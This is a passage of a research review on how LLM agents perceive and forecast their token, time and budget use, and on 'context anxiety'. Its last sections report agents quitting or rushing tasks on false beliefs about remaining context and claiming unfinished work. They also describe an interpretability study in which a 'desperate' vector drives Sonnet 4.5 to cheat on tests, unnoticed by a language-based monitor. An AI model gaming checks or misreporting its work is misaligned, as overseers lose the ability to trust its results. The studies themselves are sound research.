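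This estimate can go up as well as down. In Qwen3 4B's answers, it jumped by about 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", where the model starts to reconsider, but hardly changed at comparable tokens elsewhere. The jump could mean that the model represents the additional work to come, or just that the probe gives the word "Wait" a high weight. Merzouk and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these explanations.

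The probes also don't seem to detect a general-purpose counter. Probes trained on answers that count up or down did not beat the median guess on ordinary text in any of 22 combinations of model and datasets. Surface features of the prompt, such as its length and wording, gave about half the improvement that the Llama probe achieved at the end of the prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports weaker results for chains of reasoning. On most of its tasks, the model's activity at the start of the reasoning was a poor and unstable predictor of total length. The two apparent exceptions were tasks where the reasoning length depended on the length of the input, which the model could see.

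Probes can detect how far a model has progressed through a chain of reasoning, but only coarsely. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes predicted which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached with about 30% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Asking the model for a number

A probe can find a length signal in a model that the model can't use when asked how long a text is. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* by having three small open models write 1,000 summaries with targets of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The models did well on short texts, but their errors grew steadily with length. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at estimating words than tokens, perhaps because text rarely shows where one token ends and the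 next begins.

*TASE* (2025), a benchmark that includes token counting, found the same decline in nearly every model it tested, and accuracy dropped sharply even at moderate lengths. One model did not show this decline at up to 250 words or tokens, so better design or training can help at that scale.

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. For the longer prompts, the models repeatedly gave a few oddly specific values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens, which the researchers suspect come from token counts in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Stating the true count so far partway through the prompt improved the estimates. It helped more at the three-quarter mark than at the quarter mark, presumably because the model had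 less text left to estimate.

The most realistic test uses the histories of real agents. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) took 29 runs on *LOCA-bench*, the office tasks described above, and stopped each one where the agent first chose to move material out of its context. They removed every token count from each history and cut it to at most 100,000 tokens. Then they asked four models for the size of the whole history and of single messages or tool results within it. They also asked which of two messages or tool results was larger, using pairs in which the larger was at most twice the size of the smaller.

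| Model | Typical error, whole history | Typical error, single block | Picked the larger block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 37% | 67% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 35% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 28% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 24% | 68% |

Even the smallest of these typical errors, 43%, would put an estimate for a 100,000-token history off by 43,000 tokens. The estimates for whole histories were also essentially uncorrelated with the true sizes, so multiplying them by a constant wouldn't fix them. The models were better at comparing two blocks, where guessing would be right half the time.

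When Xu and colleagues added a table listing the sizes, all four models' error in estimating the size of the whole history fell to zero. This mostly shows that the models can copy a number from a table. Even with the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the larger block only 83% of the time, though some of its misses may come from badly formatted answers.

Models also misjudge the length of work they have just finished. *Lost in Context* had six models attempt the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then asked each to estimate how many tokens its solution had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning showed context anxiety and 19% too low when it didn't. The paper concludes that overestimating leads to the anxiety. But the models gave their estimates after the attempt, so a model that had just written that the task was too long may have picked a high number to match.

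### Telling the time

Time is harder to infer than tokens, because the same text can take very different amounts of time to produce. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could convert tokens to seconds if it knew its own speed. But speed depends on the hardware. For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one (Garikaparthi, 2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*). Tool calls add delays that don't depend on the model's speed.

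Garikaparthi asked models how long they had taken right after they finished a task, without showing them any timestamps. GPT-4o's typical estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. On longer agent tasks, GPT-4o underestimated instead, giving 30 seconds for work that took ten minutes.

Recent agents are much better at estimating how long they have run, mainly because their histories contain many clock readings. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. With the session intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, which is less than a minute for a ten-minute run. With timestamps and other time cues removed, the factor rose to 5.38, which would mean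 estimating the same run at about two minutes or 54 minutes. For Astra and Fable, it rose to about 2.6. The agents had often been searching their own transcripts for clock readings.

The collapse was much smaller on the tasks that involved real agent work. With the ten science questions excluded, the typical error without time cues was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The number of visible events may explain some of this, since it correlated closely with running time (0.91) in an earlier test in Claude Code. The version without time cues also left out the models' hidden reasoning, so some of the added error may come from that missing text rather than from the missing time cues.

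An agent with access to a clock still has to check it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told three agents, Astra, Sol and Fable, to work for a set time on 222 tasks, from about a minute to 60 hours. All three could check the time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. On one hard question with a limit of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then noted that it wanted to pace itself against the time limit, and answered at 15 minutes. Swapping Fable's and Astra's harnesses on some tasks changed the results far less than the choice of model did.

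Clock readings don't always lead to good decisions either. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines whether agents consider how much time has passed between turns when they decide whether to call a tool, for example to refresh information that may be out of date. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's summary of the paper, agents kept failing even with timestamps.

### Anthropic's context count

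The simplest solution is to tell the agent how many tokens it has used. Anthropic's context awareness feature, introduced with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, does this. The API states the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens, in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. After each tool call, it adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". The count includes images, and the feature is on by default.

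Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these messages. As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for this. It also lists Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated on Anthropic's own platforms, so the feature is likely to disappear unless a newer model gets it.

The count covers only the context window, not the total for the run. It also updates only after tool calls, so a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before its next call has to estimate how many tokens it has used since the last update. The software company Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much context it had left.

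### Task budgets

Anthropic's task budgets instead show how much remains of an allowance set by the developer. The developer chooses the total, and the API rejects any total below 20,000 tokens. The API then inserts a countdown that updates as Claude reasons, calls tools, writes text and reads tool results. The budget is advisory and covers one agentic turn, meaning everything Claude does in response to one user message, which can take many requests.

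In the documentation's example, a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens and asks it to check some code for security problems. Claude runs two commands and writes a report, which takes three requests. The harness sends the full history with each request, but only the new content counts against the budget.

| Request | New tokens counted | Budget left | Tokens sent by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
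| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 | about 20 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool output, 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 88,200 | about 7,800 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool output, 6,000 of report | 81,000 | about 13,000 |
| Total | 19,000 | | about 20,820 |

Claude has used 19,000 tokens of its budget. Inspect's default meter, which adds all the tokens sent to the model to all the tokens it writes, would count about 35,800 for the same work.

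If the user now replies "Continue", a new turn starts with a fresh budget of 100,000 tokens. The countdown currently includes earlier turns that are still in the context, so it would show about 81,000 tokens left before Claude had done any of the new work.

Without compaction, the number of tokens an agent uses in a turn closely follows the growth of its context. When Anthropic's server compacts the history partway through a turn, the agent gains room in its context window, but the tokens it has already used that turn still count against its budget. Tokens from before the turn don't count, even if a compaction at the start of the turn summarises them.

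When the developer's own code compacts the conversation, the server can't count the tokens in the deleted text. The developer has to supply the remaining budget, or the countdown resets to the full total. In the documentation's example, the budget is 128,000 tokens, and the developer removes messages totaling 45,000 and sets the remaining budget to 83,000. The 45,000 must exclude anything still in the conversation, including the new summary, because the server counts those tokens itself. A developer who subtracts them too will count them twice and make the countdown too low, so an agent could stop too early even if it follows the countdown correctly.

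Most current Claude models support task budgets in beta, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 don't. Claude Code doesn't support them with any model, so developers have to use the API directly.

### Signals from the harness

A harness can supply its own count to any model. The status line in *CodeClash* does this, and a prompt add-on called Budget Tracker does it for tool calls. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* writes the total and remaining budget into every turn in plain language. Its two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, still struggled to finish tasks within budget until they were trained further.

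Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, gives more detail than a single total. After each tool result, it shows the remaining budget and a table of everything in the context, with the approximate size, age and status of each block. An agent can then see what is using the space, such as an old search result that takes up 20,000 tokens, as well as how much is left. In a test on web research, the table used at most about 340 tokens per turn.

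Shao and colleagues store an agent's context in a file that the agent can edit with ordinary shell commands. Such an agent could measure its context directly, as it would any other file.

### Markers inside a reply

Most of these counts arrive between steps, which doesn't help a model in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning. Xiao and colleagues interrupted models at the end of each sentence to insert the number of tokens written so far. The prompt explained what the number meant, and the models had no extra training. With the running count, Qwen3 8B's summaries came within 10 tokens of a target length 58% of the time, up from 15% without it. Its average miss fell from 52 tokens to 23. The smaller Qwen3 4B also hit the target more often, but its average miss rose slightly, from 58 tokens to 61.

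*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds new symbols, called control tokens, to the model's vocabulary. The prompt states the budget, and the software inserts a control token each time the model has used another eighth of it, so a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens gets one every 250 tokens. Control tokens mean nothing to a model that hasn't been trained on them, so Wen and colleagues first trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions that included them.

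Marking fractions of the budget keeps the set of symbols small. With a marker every 50 tokens, a budget of 10,000 would need 200 different symbols, and a larger budget would need symbols the model had never seen. Wen and colleagues compared the options on a set of mathematics problems using the smaller model. Eight markers per budget worked better than markers at fixed spacings or no markers. A marker every 250 tokens did better than one every 50, so more frequent markers don't necessarily help.

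## Can an agent forecast what a task will still cost?

Agents can't reliably forecast the remaining cost of a task. They usually guess too low, and they often expect to finish tasks that they go on to fail. Part of the error is unavoidable, because even when the same agent repeats the same task, its cost can vary widely. But once a run is under way, a small statistical model trained on past runs forecasts better than the agents do, so the record of a run contains information that agents fail to use.

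A usage counter doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only what the agent has already used.

### Replaying finished runs

The replay experiment by Lin and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the most detailed test of forecasting during a run. They recorded runs by five models in four environments without enforcing any budget, so they knew the resources each run actually used.

| Environment | Task | Budget used for the forecasts |
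|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid, where one bad push can ruin the puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question that takes several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix a real software issue | Tokens, with a separate cap for each set of runs |
| Warehouse | Manage an electronics firm's stock for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

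After turn 5 of a replay, for example, the model that had produced the run saw the first five turns of that run, the usage so far and the cap. It had to give a range for the remaining usage, or answer "impossible" if it no longer expected to finish within the budget. Since the run was already over, Lin and colleagues could compare each answer with what happened. Replaying also kept the tokens used to write forecasts out of the run's total.

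The models made these forecasts with little or no reasoning and at most 800 tokens of output, so a model that reasoned for longer might forecast more accurately.

### Scoring a range

A good range should contain the true figure and be narrow enough to plan with. If the model gives a range from L to H and the true remaining cost is R, its score is:

score = 1 − (H − L) / R, if R lies between L and H

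The score is 0 if the range does not contain R or is at least as wide as R. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0 if the run later succeeded. Failed runs don't count towards this score.

Suppose 1,000 tokens really remain.

| Range | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 100 | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 | Yes | 400 | 0.6 |
| 500 to 1,500 | Yes | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 to 900 | No | 500 | 0 |

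This rule is harsh because a model that can't predict whether 500 or 1,500 tokens remain gets no credit for reporting that uncertainty. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true figure. But the hit rate rewards ranges too wide to be useful, such as one to a million tokens, which would almost always contain the true figure.

### Low guesses and late alarms

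The table shows the hit rate for each model, with the share of tasks it completed in brackets. Warehouse has no completion rate because its outcome is the amount of cash the firm ends up with, not success or failure. For the forecasts, Lin and colleagues set cash targets that half of the runs had reached within budget.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
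| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% (72%) | 23% (76%) | 46% (56%) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% (69%) | 37% (71%) | 45% (52%) | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% (69%) | 21% (54%) | 9% (39%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% (58%) | 21% (68%) | 36% (35%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% (33%) | 0% (35%) | 11% (7%) | 17% |

The best result, Gemini's on Warehouse, was only 50%. When the ranges missed, they were usually too low. Lin and colleagues report this for all twenty combinations of model and environment and at every stage of the run, although in one chart caption they limit it to most models. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models had the most balanced errors. Within an environment, models that completed fewer tasks tended to be more optimistic about the cost.

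The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still gave a range rather than answering "impossible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, the "impossible" answers were accurate enough that Lin and colleagues could use them to stop some failing runs early.

This result probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Lin and colleagues judge each forecast by how a single run ended. If an agent has a 70% chance of finishing from a certain point, "feasible" is the sensible answer, but it would count as a mistake in three runs out of ten. To find out how many failing runs were already hopeless, an experimenter would have to continue each one many times from the same point.

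The forecasts changed as the models saw more of a run, but they didn't always improve. Lin and colleagues measure feasibility judgments by averaging the F1 scores for "feasible" and "impossible" answers, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40% for forecasts after the first turn to 62% for forecasts across the whole run, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

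In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple projection that assumes spending will continue at its average rate. If a firm had spent $200,000 in the first four of eleven turns, the projection would be another $350,000. The models usually beat the projection for storage space, especially early in the run, but the projection was often just as good for money.

### Good agents aren't always good forecasters

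The table gives little evidence that an agent that is better at a task is also better at forecasting how much of its budget the task will use. Opus completed the most tasks on both SWE-bench and Search-R1, but its ranges were right less often than GPT-5.2's on SWE-bench and less often than Sonnet's on Search-R1.

Lin and colleagues conclude that completing tasks and forecasting their cost are separate abilities, and cite a correlation of about 0.35. However, they give this figure for three different pairs of variables. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and hit rate. Later, it is the correlation between task success and feasibility judgments, and then between hit rate and feasibility judgments. They also say the comparison with task success covers twenty combinations, although only fifteen have a success rate.

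Recalculating from the published scores gives correlations of about 0.44 between success and hit rate, 0.45 between success and feasibility, and 0.33 between hit rate and feasibility. The mix-up doesn't overturn the conclusion. Qwen3-235B was the weakest model at the tasks and usually the weakest forecaster, and it accounts for most of the link between success and hit rate. Without it, that correlation falls to about −0.06, so among the four stronger models, success at the tasks is almost unrelated to the accuracy of the ranges.

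### What training changed

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast on an easier version of Sokoban with one box and a 6×6 grid. They first trained it on 794 examples with correct answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning with rewards for good forecasts.

Fine-tuning alone raised the accuracy of the model's feasibility judgments from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%, well above the model's starting accuracy. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the right form of answer. But the model may instead have learned a shortcut from the examples that works only in this puzzle, such as treating high token use as a sign of failure.

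Accurate ranges were harder to teach. The hit rate rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training, and the midpoint of the range was typically off by 28%. Lin and colleagues describe 47% as a cap on what this training achieved, but it applies only to this Sokoban experiment. In their wider results, the same model scored 56.7% on Search-R1, 78.5% for costs in Warehouse, and 0% on SWE-bench. Two other small models scored 0% on Sokoban.

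Even on Sokoban, the hit rate depends on how wide the ranges are. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to give ranges of 1,000 tokens on either side of its estimate, the ranges contained the true figure 90% to 97% of the time. But such ranges are nearly useless, because each is 2,000 tokens wide and the budget is only 2,500.

Reinforcement learning failed when the model had not been fine-tuned first. Correctly answering "impossible" earned a reward of 0.2, while a good range could earn up to 1.8. But without fine-tuning, the model rarely produced a good range, and a bad one earned nothing, so the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

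What the models learned also transferred poorly to other tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different environment, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they earned on the original one. The model trained on Search-R1 produced no correct ranges at all on Sokoban. This makes sense if forecasting depends on knowing how long a particular kind of task usually takes, because learning the typical length of a web search would teach a model little about the typical length of a box puzzle.

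### Estimates before the work starts

A user deciding whether a job is worth its price needs a forecast before the run begins. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using eight models and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people have checked. Each model attempted every issue four times. In separate sessions, the same models estimated how many tokens each issue would take. They could explore the code and run existing tests first, but not fix anything. The prompt included one worked example and asked for separate estimates for phases such as reading, debugging and checking.

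All eight models underestimated their token usage. The best correlation between estimated and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared). A developer could correct the bias by scaling every estimate up, but the estimates would still not explain most of the differences between tasks.

The estimates were especially low for input tokens, which may be because the harness resends the growing history at every step. In the earlier example, a run starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. If an agent expects 20 steps and takes 40, its output is twice what it expected, but its total input rises from 580,000 tokens to 1.96 million, more than three times as much.

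Re-sent history can't fully explain why models underestimate their usage. In the SWE-bench test by Lin and colleagues, the usage figures excluded that history, and the models still guessed too low.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether their worked example, which totaled about 1.27 million tokens, had pulled the estimates down. They repeated the test without it for only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, because most of the other models stopped following the instructions without an example. Removing the example made both models underestimate even more and lowered their correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21.

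Forecasting can also be expensive, and a more expensive estimate isn't necessarily better. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much and GPT-5.2 less than 6%.

Human estimates of difficulty only roughly predict how many tokens an agent will use. Experts had rated how long each issue would take a professional developer, and 11% of the issues rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. An agent may need to go through many files to resolve an issue that looks simple to a developer, and may already know the answer to one that looks hard.

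### How much of the error is unavoidable?

No one can predict exactly what a run will cost if the cost varies each time the same agent attempts the same task. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. More typically, the most expensive of four runs by a given model on a given task cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

The typical spread between runs of the same task roughly indicates the minimum forecast error. Suppose four runs of one task use 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0 million tokens. A forecast of 1.5 million is off by 350,000 tokens on average, or 23% of the forecast. No other single forecast would have a lower average error, however much the forecaster knew about the task.

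Some of this randomness is present in every call to the model. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent reasoning models the same question repeatedly and found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. They call this variation an irreducible noise floor for any predictor. Over an agent's run, long and short replies partly cancel out, but a different reply can lead the agent to open another file or try another fix, which changes the rest of the run.

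Randomness doesn't explain why the forecasts are so often too low, because a forecast of the median would be too high about as often as too low. The bias may arise because a few runs use far more tokens than the rest. A model that forecasts the most common token count would then guess too low more than half the time, even if it knew the full distribution. It could correct this by forecasting a higher number.

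Randomness doesn't fully explain the weak correlation in the estimates that Bai and colleagues collected either, because they averaged each task's usage over four runs, which removes some of the random variation. Much of the remaining error must come from failing to predict which tasks have high usage.

Comparing agents with a better forecaster shows more directly how much of their forecasting error they could avoid. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical predictor on records of agent runs. The predictor breaks a run into segments and estimates how many calls each segment will take, how much text it will add to the context and what other resources it will use, so it can account for the history that the harness resends at each later call. It updates the forecast after every call without using a language model.

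They compared this predictor with the agents' own forecasts and with a fixed guess equal to the median from past runs. The table shows the average error in tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where the median run used roughly 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the harness.

| Forecast | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| GPT-5.4's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
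| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the run, GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the trained predictor. The pattern was similar across six models and four sets of tasks, where the predictor was on average 2.2% worse than the best alternative in each case. Much of the error at this stage may be unavoidable with the information available.

During the run, GPT-5.4 barely beat the fixed guess, even though it could see what had happened so far. The predictor's error was more than a third lower than GPT-5.4's. Across all models and tasks, the predictor beat the best alternative by an average of 27.8% at this stage. It relied most on the size of the latest input, the number of unfinished items in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. An agent can see its plan and failed attempts, so at least some of its forecasting error looks avoidable.

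The predictor had an advantage because it had learned from earlier runs by the same model on the same kind of task. When Ouyang and colleagues tried it on a new type of task without giving it any examples, its error during the run was 47% higher than the agents' own. After it had learned from 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% lower than theirs. Experience with similar tasks also made a large difference in the training experiments by Lin and colleagues. A harness could supply some of that experience by telling the agent how much compute similar tasks have used, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this.

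Agents could also give better calibrated ranges. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The agents' ranges contained it 53% of the time before the run and 77% during it. The predictor's ranges contained it 82% and 91% of the time, largely because they were wider. Before the run, they were about twice as wide as the agents'.

### Can an agent tell that it is going to fail?

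Forecasting how much more budget a task will use is pointless if the agent won't finish it, and some failures are hard to predict. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. They measured how often a successful run had a higher confidence score than a failed one, which would be 50% by guessing. The figure was 85% at the end of the run but no more than 60% halfway through. Other signals, such as the probability the model gave to its own words, did no better at the halfway point, and neither did combinations of signals.

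Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, agents clearly switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth search, which combined two of the clues, led it to the right person, and it answered correctly. The first two scores, 70% and 65%, were about a line of search it then abandoned, so they were a poor guide to how the run would end.

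In coding tasks, an agent's early choices have more lasting effects because it later has to work with the files it changed. When three of the models attempted a set of command-line tasks, their confidence halfway through separated successes from failures 66% to 78% of the time. So the late alarms that Lin and colleagues found may be partly unavoidable, more so in research than in coding.

The models' overall confidence is easier to fault, because an agent could learn that most of its runs fail even if it has no way to know which ones will. Halfway through the research runs, the models were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

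Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found an even larger gap on 100 difficult coding tasks. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded 22% of the time. They also had a second copy of each model judge partly finished runs. The copies' confidence estimates fell as the runs went on, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed.

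Claude Opus 4.5 went from overestimating its chance of success to underestimating it. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its runs to 17% three-quarters of the way through, while 27% of the runs succeeded. If it had stopped whenever its estimate was low, it would have abandoned some runs that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed.

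## What do agents do when they believe they are running out?

Some agents hurry, summarise their work or finish early when they believe they have little context or budget left, even if they are wrong. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the companies that described this behaviour didn't publish how often it happens. There is much less evidence that a shortage of tokens makes agents cheat or claim work they haven't done. Agents do both even when they have plenty of tokens left, and hardly anyone has varied the stated budget to test whether they do so more often when it is small.

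### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger window

Cognition adapted its coding agent, Devin, to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its scores on whole tasks by 12%. But the model also behaved differently as its context filled. Cognition described this behavior in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a post that *Lost in Context* credits with coining the term "context anxiety".

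*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports Cognition's finding that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and make quicker decisions when it believed it was nearing its token limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. Cognition also found that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

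Cognition stopped the shortcuts by turning on a trial version of the model's one-million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens.

Suppose the context holds 150,000 tokens. With the ordinary window, Sonnet has 50,000 left. With the fix, it still has 50,000 before it reaches Cognition's cap, but as far as it knows, it has 850,000. The shortcuts stopped with the fix even though the amount of text and the usable room were the same, which suggests that the model's belief about its limit caused them.

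The fix resembles the missing experiment on stated windows described earlier. But it wasn't a controlled comparison, and turning on the larger window may have changed more than the model's belief.

Anthropic had the same trouble with its own harness for long coding jobs. It reported in March 2026 that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so it used context resets, which pass the work to a fresh agent. Compaction frees up room in the context, but Anthropic says it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The summary may, for example, still show the agent that it is deep into a long job.

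The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each job as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight". Neither account reports how often either model did this.

The two models may also have received different information, because Sonnet 4.5 gets the automatic context count described earlier and Opus 4.5 doesn't. Opus may have learned not to rush, or it may just have had no count to remind it of the limit.

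### Giving up on long answers

*Lost in Context* tried to measure how often context anxiety leads to failure. It used the Tower of Hanoi test described earlier, with 2 to 12 disks. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so it grows from 3 moves to 4,095. Language models acting as judges searched the reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. The paper attributed a failure to anxiety if the model gave up while claiming it lacked the resources, and to a lack of ability if the model tried and got the answer wrong.

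| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 has one of the lowest shares. That doesn't contradict Cognition's account, because each puzzle takes a single reply, while Cognition observed long runs in which the context gradually filled.

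Some of the worry was justified. By the paper's own estimate, each move takes about 25 tokens for a Claude model, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens. The Claude models could write at most 64,000. (The estimate may be too high, since the paper also has Sonnet 4.5 solving 2% of these puzzles.)

Impossible puzzles don't explain all of Sonnet 3.7's anxiety-driven failures. The 12-disk puzzles account for about a third of its failures overall. Even if it gave up on every one of them, about 59% of its other failures would still be anxiety-driven.

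The judges were also fairly unreliable. When checked against three people's labels for 50 samples of reasoning, they missed 20% of the anxious samples and wrongly flagged 21% of the others.

After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower when the reasoning showed anxiety. The paper attributes this drop to anxiety, but it never varied the token limit. Part of the gap also exists by definition, because a model that calls the answer too long and stops has failed the task. Correct Tower of Hanoi answers were 54% longer when the reasoning showed anxiety, but correct answers to the shortest-path puzzles were shorter.

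### Newer models with a live gauge

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a harness from NVIDIA. The agents answered questions about US government finances from a large set of documents and worked on machine-learning competitions. They could compact any part of their history whenever they chose. A live gauge showed how full the context was, and a warning appeared near the limit. The context budget ranged from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Devoto and colleagues enforced whatever budget they stated, so their results can't separate the effect of believing that context is running out from the effect of the limit itself.

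With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to its first warning by acknowledging it and giving a final answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their context and kept working. Across all budgets, Opus compacted in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others.

This looks much like the behavior Cognition described in Sonnet 4.5 more than a year earlier. Finishing at the warning can be sensible, since the limit was real, a run that kept exceeding it counted as a wrong answer, and Opus may already have found what it needed. But at small budgets Opus scored lower than it did when the harness compacted automatically, so it probably missed some correct answers by finishing instead of making room.

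Devoto and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for a different habit, compacting long before space runs out. In the main tests, they told the agents to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full, and most agents waited until about then. Without that instruction, Kimi typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek at 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it did so at 16% of a 128,000-token budget, or after about 20,000 tokens.

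Compacting early can lose useful information. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more and no timing instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable drop.

An agent that compacts early may have learned to keep its context small whether or not it believes space is short. Kimi's developers, for example, penalised overly long runs during training, and Devoto and colleagues suggest this may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has room.

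### A "desperation" signal inside Sonnet 4.5

An agent's text may not reveal how it responds to a shortage. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity instead. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. They called the resulting pattern an emotion vector, and could measure its strength at any point in another text. They stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

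In one Claude Code session, the model's reasoning included the line "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." At that point, the "desperate" emotion vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. The researchers chose this transcript from those where the vectors were most active, so it doesn't show how common the response is. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the immediate text rather than a lasting state, so the signal may have faded within a few sentences.

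In other experiments, the researchers amplified or suppressed the vectors while the model worked on seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required a function to add up 100,000 numbers in a tenth of a millisecond, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The model could report the problem or find a way to cheat, such as writing code that works only for the lists in the tests. It cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed, and about 70% of the time with it strongly amplified. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

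Amplifying the "desperate" vector sometimes made the model cheat without any sign of agitation in its text, so a monitor that looks for panicky language could miss this cheating.

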